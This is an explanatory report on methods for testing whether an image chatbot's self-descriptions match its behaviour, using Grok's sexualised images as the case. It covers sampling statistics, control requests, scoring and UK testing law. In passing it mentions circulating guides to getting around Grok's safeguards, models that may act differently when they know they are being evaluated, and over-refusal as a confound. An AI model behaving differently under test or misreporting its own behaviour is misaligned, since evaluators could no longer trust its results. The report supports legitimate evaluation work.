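A more serious problem is that the formula treats all 98 requests as independent, and some clearly weren't. In at least one conversation, a reporter got an image and then made more extreme requests, which Grok also granted. Requests from one reporter may also have shared an account, a photograph or a writing style. Ten images from one conversation are much weaker evidence about Grok in general than ten images from ten separate conversations.

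*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for this, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of requests in a group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). The design effect multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error.

If ρ were 0.3 (an invented figure) and the nine reporters shared the requests equally, the variance would be about 2.5 times as large in the first round and 2.1 times as large in the second. The interval for the difference would widen to about −12 to +40 points. Corrections of this size are not unusual. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage more than tripled the standard error for one reading-comprehension test. Nine reporters are also too few for the usual corrections to work well.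 *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups.

If the reporters made the same requests with the same photographs in both rounds, a tester could compare each request's two results. This would remove some of the variation between requests and could narrow the interval. Miller recommends such paired comparisons, but they require the individual results, which the published totals don't include.

The reporters would have needed about 140 independent requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%.

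### A protocol for comparing words with behaviour

There is no settled procedure for testing a chatbot's denial. The US standards agency NIST writes in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers the design and running of tests, but only tests that a program grades automatically. The studies by Gondil and Mittal suggest a basic design, which is to ask the model about itself in one conversation and test it in another. For an image chatbot, the full procedure could look like this:

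1. Write down the claim, the definition of nudity, the number of requests and the scoring rules before the test starts.
2. Ask the chatbot about itself in many fresh sessions, using several wordings.
3. Request images in separate fresh sessions that don't mention those answers.
4. Mix in harmless control requests to check that the image tool is working.
5. Repeat the test at each entry point and with each type of account.
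6. Record the date, time, country, settings and any version number the product displays.
7. Give the outputs to scorers who don't know what the chatbot said about itself.
8. Publish the result of every attempt, including errors.
9. Send the same requests again after each update.

Testers should ask only for pictures of imaginary people who are clearly adults, and only where such images are lawful. They should use ordinary, plainly worded requests, upload no photographs of real people, and not try to get around safeguards.

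### Asking for the self-report

The question put to the chatbot has to match the claim being tested. If the test measures what happens when people ask for a nude, the question should be "Would you make one if I asked?", not whether the chatbot can make one, is allowed to or already has.

Testers need to word the question in several ways because the user's phrasing can influence the answer. They could ask one neutral question, one that suggests the chatbot produces nude images, and one that suggests it doesn't. If the chatbot denies producing them all three times, it is at least not just agreeing with the user.

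Testers should also keep every answer. Mittal asked each model about each category three times but kept only the longest usable answer. That was reasonable for extracting a detailed rule, but it hides how much the answers varied. Mittal's prompt also told the models that their answers would be compared with their actual responses. Ordinary users don't usually say this, and saying it might change the chatbot's answer.

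It also helps to ask the chatbot, in separate sessions, how image chatbots in general respond to such requests, a control question adapted from Blandfort and Pawar. If the chatbot gives much the same answer about other chatbots as about itself, it may have no specific information about its own behaviour.

### Requesting the images

Each request needs its own fresh session, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. Otherwise, the chatbot might refuse because it has just said that it would, and the test would measure its consistency within a conversation. The drawback, which Gondil acknowledges for text, is that real conversations have a history. Testers could add a second set of sessions in which the same ordinary conversation comes before every request, but they should report those results separately.

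Testers who can send only a limited number of requests have to choose between trying more wordings and repeating each wording more often. Larsen recommends sending each wording one to ten times, depending on the temperature, to find out what a model usually does. But ten runs can easily miss an outcome that happens one time in 50, so this advice isn't suited to testing whether a chatbot never produces nude images.

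For estimating an overall rate, different wordings are more useful than repeats. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The variance of the estimated rate is then

variance = [1/12 + 1/(6K)] / N

where N is the number of different questions and K is the number of times the tester asks each one. With 300 requests in total, 300 wordings used once give a standard error of 2.9 points, and 30 wordings used ten times each give 5.8 points. The numbers would be different for nude images, since most wordings probably have a low chance of producing one, but using more wordings would still be better.

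If testers repeat a wording, they shouldn't count the answers as independent. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing such tests, treats all the answers to one question as a single group.

Testers who use an operator's programming interface may be able to set the temperature, and a lower setting would make the results more consistent. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it changes the model's behaviour. At a temperature of zero, testers would be measuring a product that the public doesn't use.

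### Control requests

A chatbot may fail to produce an image for several reasons. Grok failed to produce a sexualised image for 24 of the Reuters requests, but only seven of its replies called a request inappropriate. At other times it returned an error, didn't reply, or made a picture of a different person who seemed to be AI-generated, according to NDTV's text. Some of the errors may have come from a filter and others from ordinary technical faults.

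A harmless control request helps to tell these apart. Just before or after asking for a nude, the tester opens another fresh session on the same account and asks for something like a bowl of fruit or an adult in a winter coat. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| Request for a nude | Harmless control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusal | Picture | The language model refused |
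| Error or no response | Picture | Probably a filter |
| Error or no response | Error or no response | The image tool was down, or the account was restricted |
| Written refusal | Error or no response | The model refused, but the generator wasn't available anyway |
| Clothed or toned-down picture | Picture | The product changed the request, or the generator didn't follow it |

The third and fourth rows should not count as evidence that the product delivers no nudes. Suppose a tester sends 300 requests and gets no nudes, for an upper bound of about 1%. If the controls show that the image tool was down for 200 of them, only 100 requests count and the bound rises to about 3%. The plan has to include the rule for excluding such requests from the start, because otherwise a tester could use it to remove inconvenient results.

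Control requests also show whether a chatbot's behavior matches what it says only because it refuses too much. Mittal's tests included 1,974 prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The most consistent model, o4-mini, refused all of them, while Llama 3.3 70B refused 30%. A chatbot that refuses almost everything will rarely produce something it said it would refuse. So some of the image controls should be close to nudity, such as a swimmer in a full wetsuit or a draped marble statue. If the chatbot refuses those as well, its claim that it never makes nudes may be accurate, but only because it avoids human bodies altogether.

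The rival chatbots in the Reuters test typically replied with warnings about consent, which suggests that they were refusing rather than malfunctioning. But Reuters doesn't mention asking them for a harmless edit of the same photographs, which would have shown whether each chatbot could edit an uploaded photograph at all.

### Entry points, accounts and dates

Results from one version of a product may not apply to another. Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, reported for CNN on 14 January that Grok's account on X had begun responding differently within days, even to paying users. Researchers at Copyleaks found that it sometimes described a scene instead of drawing it, or drew a more generic version.

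After X announced its restrictions, Guardian reporters asked the standalone app to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that the app also made short videos of the women undressing, which the reporters hadn't requested. Scorers therefore need to check the whole output, including any video, not just whether the product followed the request.

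Settings such as reasoning mode can also affect whether a chatbot answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one of their questions with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on. An image chatbot with "fast" and "thinking" modes could need a separate test of each.

Testers should switch between settings throughout the test period instead of finishing one before starting the next. If they tested the app on Monday and the website on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday could look like a difference between the two.

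Testing many settings also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Ten independent comparisons between settings that don't really differ have about a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison in the test, including any the tester might have preferred not to report.

### Scoring and publishing

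The chatbot shouldn't score its own results. In *CT0* (2026), a language model that judged the responses it had just written missed 48.9% of its own refusals. This result covers one model and only text, but a chatbot that had denied making nudes could make similar mistakes about its pictures. Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models in the study, to classify the models' rules and the ambiguous responses, but describes it as external to them. A second model agreed with 87% of its classifications of rules, so this may not have affected the results much, but an outside judge would have been safer.

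Human scorers can also be biased. Someone who has just read "I never produce nude images" may look harder for a nipple under wet fabric, or may give the product the benefit of the doubt. If the scorers see only numbered pictures in random order, with the controls mixed in, the chatbot's answer can't influence them, though they will still make some errors on borderline pictures.

Publishing every attempt lets readers recalculate the rates and check for groups of related requests. A table with the wording, settings, time and score of each attempt is enough for most purposes, so the images don't have to be published. Blandfort and Pawar released their measurements, prompts and query dates. They also fixed their main claims before scoring the final data, and reported the three outcomes that didn't come out as specified. Without such a record, a tester could try 20 definitions of nudity and report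 only the one that made the chatbot look worst.

Testers should also say whether their rate describes only the requests they used or all requests of that kind. NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy more generally, and notes that the two require different estimates of uncertainty. A tester who wrote 300 requests can be fairly precise about those 300, but much less certain that they resemble what the public types.

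### An invented example

Suppose a tester writes 400 requests for pictures of imaginary adults, some asking for nudes and others for swimwear or classical paintings. For each one, the tester describes the request in a fresh session and asks the chatbot whether it would deliver a nude image in response. In another fresh session, the tester sends the request itself. The controls show that the image tool was working every time. These are the results:

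| What the chatbot said | Delivered a nude | Delivered no nude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would not | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| It might or would | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The first row covers the 360 times the chatbot denied that it would deliver a nude. No nude appeared in 342 of those cases, so its denials were right 95% of the time.

The chatbot's denials were slightly informative. When it made a denial, the request produced no nude 95% of the time (342 of 360), but someone who ignored the chatbot and always guessed "no nude" would have been right 93% of the time (372 of 400). The chatbot made a denial before 92% of the requests that produced no nude (342 of 372) and before 64% of those that did (18 of 28), a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

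The second row is more useful. The chatbot delivered a nude 25% of the time when it hadn't denied that it would, compared with 5% when it had. Users of this product therefore have reason to take its admissions seriously.

If the chatbot had given a denial all 400 times and delivered the same pictures, 93% of its denials would have been right, but they would not have helped identify which requests were risky.

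The combined table can also hide differences between entry points. Suppose 270 of the denials came from the phone app and 90 from the website, and all 18 false ones came from the website. Every denial on the app would then be correct, though the true failure rate there could still be as high as about 1.1%. Only 80% of the denials on the website would be correct. A reader who saw only the overall figure of 95% would overestimate the risk on the app and underestimate it on the website.

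Any one of the 28 nudes refutes a general claim such as "I never produce nude images," so the table isn't needed to test it. The table helps a user judge how much to rely on the chatbot's answer about a particular request.

### Ordinary use and determined misuse

A test like this estimates what happens when people make plain requests for pictures of imaginary adults. A parent or a school could reasonably use the result to decide whether a product is suitable, if the test used the same app, settings and kind of account. It would be less useful for predicting what happens when someone tries hard to get a nude.

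If each request has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a nude, a user who asks 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Determined users also choose their wording based on what has worked for other people. A wording that ordinary users almost never type could work every time, and a test of 3,000 plain requests would probably miss it.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly. A good result in the test above wouldn't show how well the restrictions hold up against people who follow such guides. The test also leaves out photographs of real people, which were the subject of most of the complaints against Grok, because including them would create harmful images.

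The chatbot or its operator might also treat a test differently from ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar note that their controls can't detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. An operator could easily notice thousands of similar requests from a few accounts and might restrict those accounts. Having many volunteers each send a few requests from their normal accounts would reduce this problem but make the test harder to organise and supervise.

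## Judging images, sampling public output and the legal limits on testing

People can check every picture in a test of 400, but researchers who collect 20,000 or more usually need software to check most of them, and its mistakes affect the result.

### People, detectors and general models

Human raters need written rules with examples of difficult cases, such as wet fabric or a marble statue. The usual check is to have two people score the same pictures separately and see how often they agree.

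Simple agreement looks too good when nudes are rare. Suppose two raters each call 20 of 1,000 pictures nude, but only 10 of these are the same pictures. They still agree on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%, mainly because most of the pictures are obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater called 2% of pictures nude at random, they would agree 96.1% of the time (0.02² + 0.98²). Kappa is therefore only about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A third person could settle the 20 disputed pictures.

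An automatic nudity detector is a program trained on pictures that people have labelled. It typically gives each new picture a score, and the tester chooses the score above which a picture counts as nude. The detector learns the labellers' definition of nudity, which may not match the tester's. A detector trained on photographs might also do badly on cartoons and paintings.

A third option is to show the picture to a general AI model and ask about it in words. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) did this for AI Forensics with 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The tester can change the definition by rewriting the question. But the model's operator may block very explicit pictures, which are the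 ones a tester most needs to score. Testers should count any blocked pictures separately and have a person look at them.

Bouchaud found minimal attire in 53% of the images and reports that a manual check of 100 images confirmed the main proportions. This is a fairly weak check, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The proportions can also match when errors cancel out. If the model wrongly flagged five clothed people and missed five in bikinis, the total would still be right. Such errors would hardly affect an estimate of the overall share, but they would matter a lot to someone looking for particular images.

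### When nudes are rare

The errors that matter most depend on how common nudes are. Suppose a tester has 10,000 harmless pictures and 10 nudes, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures and catches 90% of nudes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 109 | 9,901 | 10,010 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged pictures, or about 8%, are nudes. A tester who reported 109 nudes would overstate the number almost elevenfold, even though the detector classified 99% of all the pictures correctly.

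There is a formula for correcting the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the correct share. But the tester has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If the tester measured it as 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would give a negative share of nudes.

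Having people look at all 109 flagged pictures is safer and takes about an hour. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the nude that the detector missed. Checking a random 300 of the unflagged pictures probably wouldn't find it either. Even if those 300 contained no nudes, the 3/n rule would still allow for nudes in up to about 1% of the unflagged pictures, or about 99 of them. A tester checking a claim of "never" should therefore set the detector to flag more pictures and accept the extra reviewing.

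False positives matter much less when what is being counted is common. If 6,500 of 10,000 pictures were sexualised, a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag only 35 of the other 3,500. This applies to the large studies of Grok, because they counted sexualised images or minimal attire instead of nudes.

### The CCDH study

Those studies sampled images Grok had already made for its users rather than requesting new ones. Such a sample reflects what people really ask for, can be very large and doesn't require anyone to create new harmful images. The main disadvantage is that requests Grok refused leave no image to sample.

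The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes its publication of 22 January, which covers the 11 days from the start of 29 December to the end of 8 January. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in that period. According to a results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them were sexualised. The estimate of 3 million follows directly:

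12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's definition of a sexualised image. The definition covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, angles or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of "a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing".

Because the random sample is so large, sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or around 30,000 images. Scoring errors could be much larger. Engadget reports that CCDH used an AI tool to identify the sexualised images and advises some caution for that reason. But South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed". Both accounts could be true if people checked some of the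 tool's decisions.

*Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, puts the tool's F1 score at 95%. I.e. a second-hand figure, but it allows a rough estimate of how much scoring errors could matter. The F1 score combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P (precision) is the share of flagged images that are sexualised, and R (recall) is the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If every flag was right, an F1 score of 95% means that the tool missed 9.5% of the sexualised images, and the true share would be about 72%, or 3.3 million images. If the tool missed nothing, the same score means that 9.5% of its flags were wrong, and the true share would be about 59%, or 2.7 million. So if the F1 score is accurate for this sample, CCDH's estimate is roughly right, but much less precise than one would expect from the sample size.

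#### Why 65% is not a share of nudes or a rate of compliance

CCDH's definition of sexualised images includes ordinary bikini pictures, so the 3 million isn't a count of nudes. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also noted that Grok typically refused outright nudity. But Engadget mentions transparent bikinis and women wearing only transparent tape, so some of the images were at least close to nudity. To find out how many were nudes, someone would have to score the sample again using a definition of nudity.

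The 65% also doesn't measure how often Grok granted requests. In a hypothetical example, users send 1,000 requests for swimwear pictures, and Grok grants 130 of them and also makes 70 landscapes. A sample of the 200 resulting images would be 65% sexualised, although Grok had granted only 13% of the swimwear requests. The sample would still be 65% sexualised if users had sent only 130 swimwear requests and Grok had granted all of them.

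The figure also doesn't show how many people were undressed without their consent, because CCDH didn't look at the prompts. A bikini picture of an imaginary adult counts the same as one made from an uploaded photograph of a colleague.

### Other samples of Grok's images

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for The New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They call their estimate conservative. Requiring an image to pass both models tends to make the count too low, because the image is excluded if either model misses it. If each model caught 90% of the images it should and their errors were independent, only 81% of the relevant images would pass both.

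The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over a single day, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. The four results look quite different at first:

| Study | Images | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
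| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | One day's posts | Early January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in definitions and dates. CCDH included men and children, while Conger and colleagues counted only women. Use of Grok also grew quickly. Conger and colleagues report that it posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk shared his bikini picture on 31 December, and 4.4 million in the next nine days. Bouchaud's sample comes mostly from before that surge.

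None of these four studies reports what share of images were nudes. A smaller sample is the most relevant to the claim "I never produce nude images". AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. That is strong evidence against "never", but it doesn't show that most of Grok's conversations led to nudity, because AI Forensics doesn't explain in its policy brief how it selected the conversations. If users had chosen to share them, they could be very unusual.

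### What a public sample leaves out

A sample of public posts misses everything people make privately on an app or website. Bouchaud collected the images on 2 January, so the sample also misses any posts that users or the company had deleted by then. If people delete the most explicit images first, the sample will look milder than what Grok produced.

As with the Reuters requests, the images in a sample are not completely independent. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users, and a few very active users could have requested many of the images.

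Researchers also need access to the posts, and the company they are studying may control that access. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, from researching sexual images made without consent. Conger and colleagues got their totals from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts from X. Outside researchers can't normally get a comparable total for images made in private, so they can't scale up a private sample the way CCDH scaled up its public one.

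A researcher who samples public output by downloading thousands of unfiltered images may end up with some that are illegal to possess. Bouchaud documented the worst examples but did not publish them. AI Forensics reported material from its 2,000 conversations to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation that handles reports of child abuse material.

### What the law lets testers do

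The law restricts testing a chatbot by requesting images more directly than it restricts sampling its public output. In the UK, creating or possessing sexual images of children is a crime even if an AI model made them, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Testing a chatbot isn't a general excuse for doing so. In November 2025, The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* reported that developers couldn't legally carry out this kind of safety testing on their own models at the time.

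Since 6 February 2026, it has also been an offence in the UK to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). If a tester uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for a nude, the request itself could be an offence even if the chatbot refuses. A tester who has the person's consent faces much less legal risk; the Reuters reporters, for example, used photographs of themselves and one another.

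Even a test that uses imaginary adults can produce an illegal picture. From 6 November 2026, it is an offence in the UK to possess certain kinds of pornographic image, including images of strangulation. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the offence covers AI-generated images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. A photorealistic picture of someone who doesn't exist could therefore count. People with a legitimate reason to have the image have a defence, but they must prove that reason. Testers should decide in advance what they will do with unexpected pictures, because a plan to save every output could require them to keep something unlawful.

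#### The UK scheme for authorised testers

The UK government has created a way to authorise some of these tests. In a letter of 12 November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson described amendments that would allow testing for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*). The amendments were proposed because testers could face prosecution if their tests created illegal images, according to the record of the later House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The plan was for the Secretary of State to authorise particular people to run tests under strict conditions. According to The Independent, those authorised could include AI developers and child protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

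The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (Kingsley Napley, 2026), but the Act doesn't give every tester a defence. The government's factsheet describes the testing defence as a power that lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to test. Parts of the Act also depend on further regulations, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces. A newsroom or university would therefore be protected only if the regulations were in force and an authorisation covered its own test.

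The scheme permits testing but doesn't seem to require it, though the children's charity NSPCC wanted the law to make it compulsory. If testing stays voluntary, the companies that agree to tests and publish the results may be those that expect to do well, so good published results wouldn't be representative of chatbots in general.

A UK authorisation would protect testers only against UK offences. Producing or possessing child abuse material is also a crime under US federal law, so an American team, or a British team working with one, would need separate legal advice.

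### Evidence without making the images

In the Dutch case, xAI had a legal reason not to test prompts that specified an age under 18, but it could have supported its claims about Grok's safeguards in other ways.

The best evidence would probably come from the operator's logs. An operator can take a random sample of the images its product has made, including those made in private and those a filter withheld. If 30,000 delivered images in the sample contained no nudes, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of delivered nudes at about 1 in 10,000. An outside auditor should choose the sample, since an operator could otherwise leave out the period before a fix. The log should also include requests that produced no image, so that the auditor can calculate how often the product complied with requests as well as what share of its images were nudes.

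AI Forensics notes that the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, so some of these records should still exist. The order preserves evidence for regulators but doesn't make it public. If the logs contain illegal images, reviewing them can raise the same legal problems as running a test, so an auditor might need authorisation for that too.

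Testing the filters separately provides a second kind of evidence. Before the Dutch hearing, xAI's lawyers wrote to Offlimits that Grok had input filters that reject certain classes of request. An engineer could disconnect the image generator, send written requests to such a filter and record which ones it blocks. This would produce no images, but the engineer would still need legal advice about the requests themselves. To check that the filter on finished images detects nudity, the engineer could use lawful substitutes, such as pictures of consenting adults.

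These results are hard to combine into a rate for the whole product. Suppose the input filter misses 2% of forbidden requests and the output filter misses 5% of forbidden images. If the errors were independent, both filters would fail for 0.1% of forbidden requests. But an ambiguous request that gets past the first filter may also produce an ambiguous image that is hard for the second to catch. If the output filter missed half of the images from requests the input filter had missed, the combined failure rate would be 1%. Testing with substitutes adds more uncertainty, because a filter that reliably detects nudity in adults might still be poor at judging whether a clothed person looks under 18.

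An audit could combine both kinds of evidence and check that the tested filters are the ones the public product uses. It would also need to cover every entry point. In the Dutch case, for example, the companies left the standalone app out of their description of the safeguards. An auditor with access to the software could have checked whether the app used the same filters without requesting any images.
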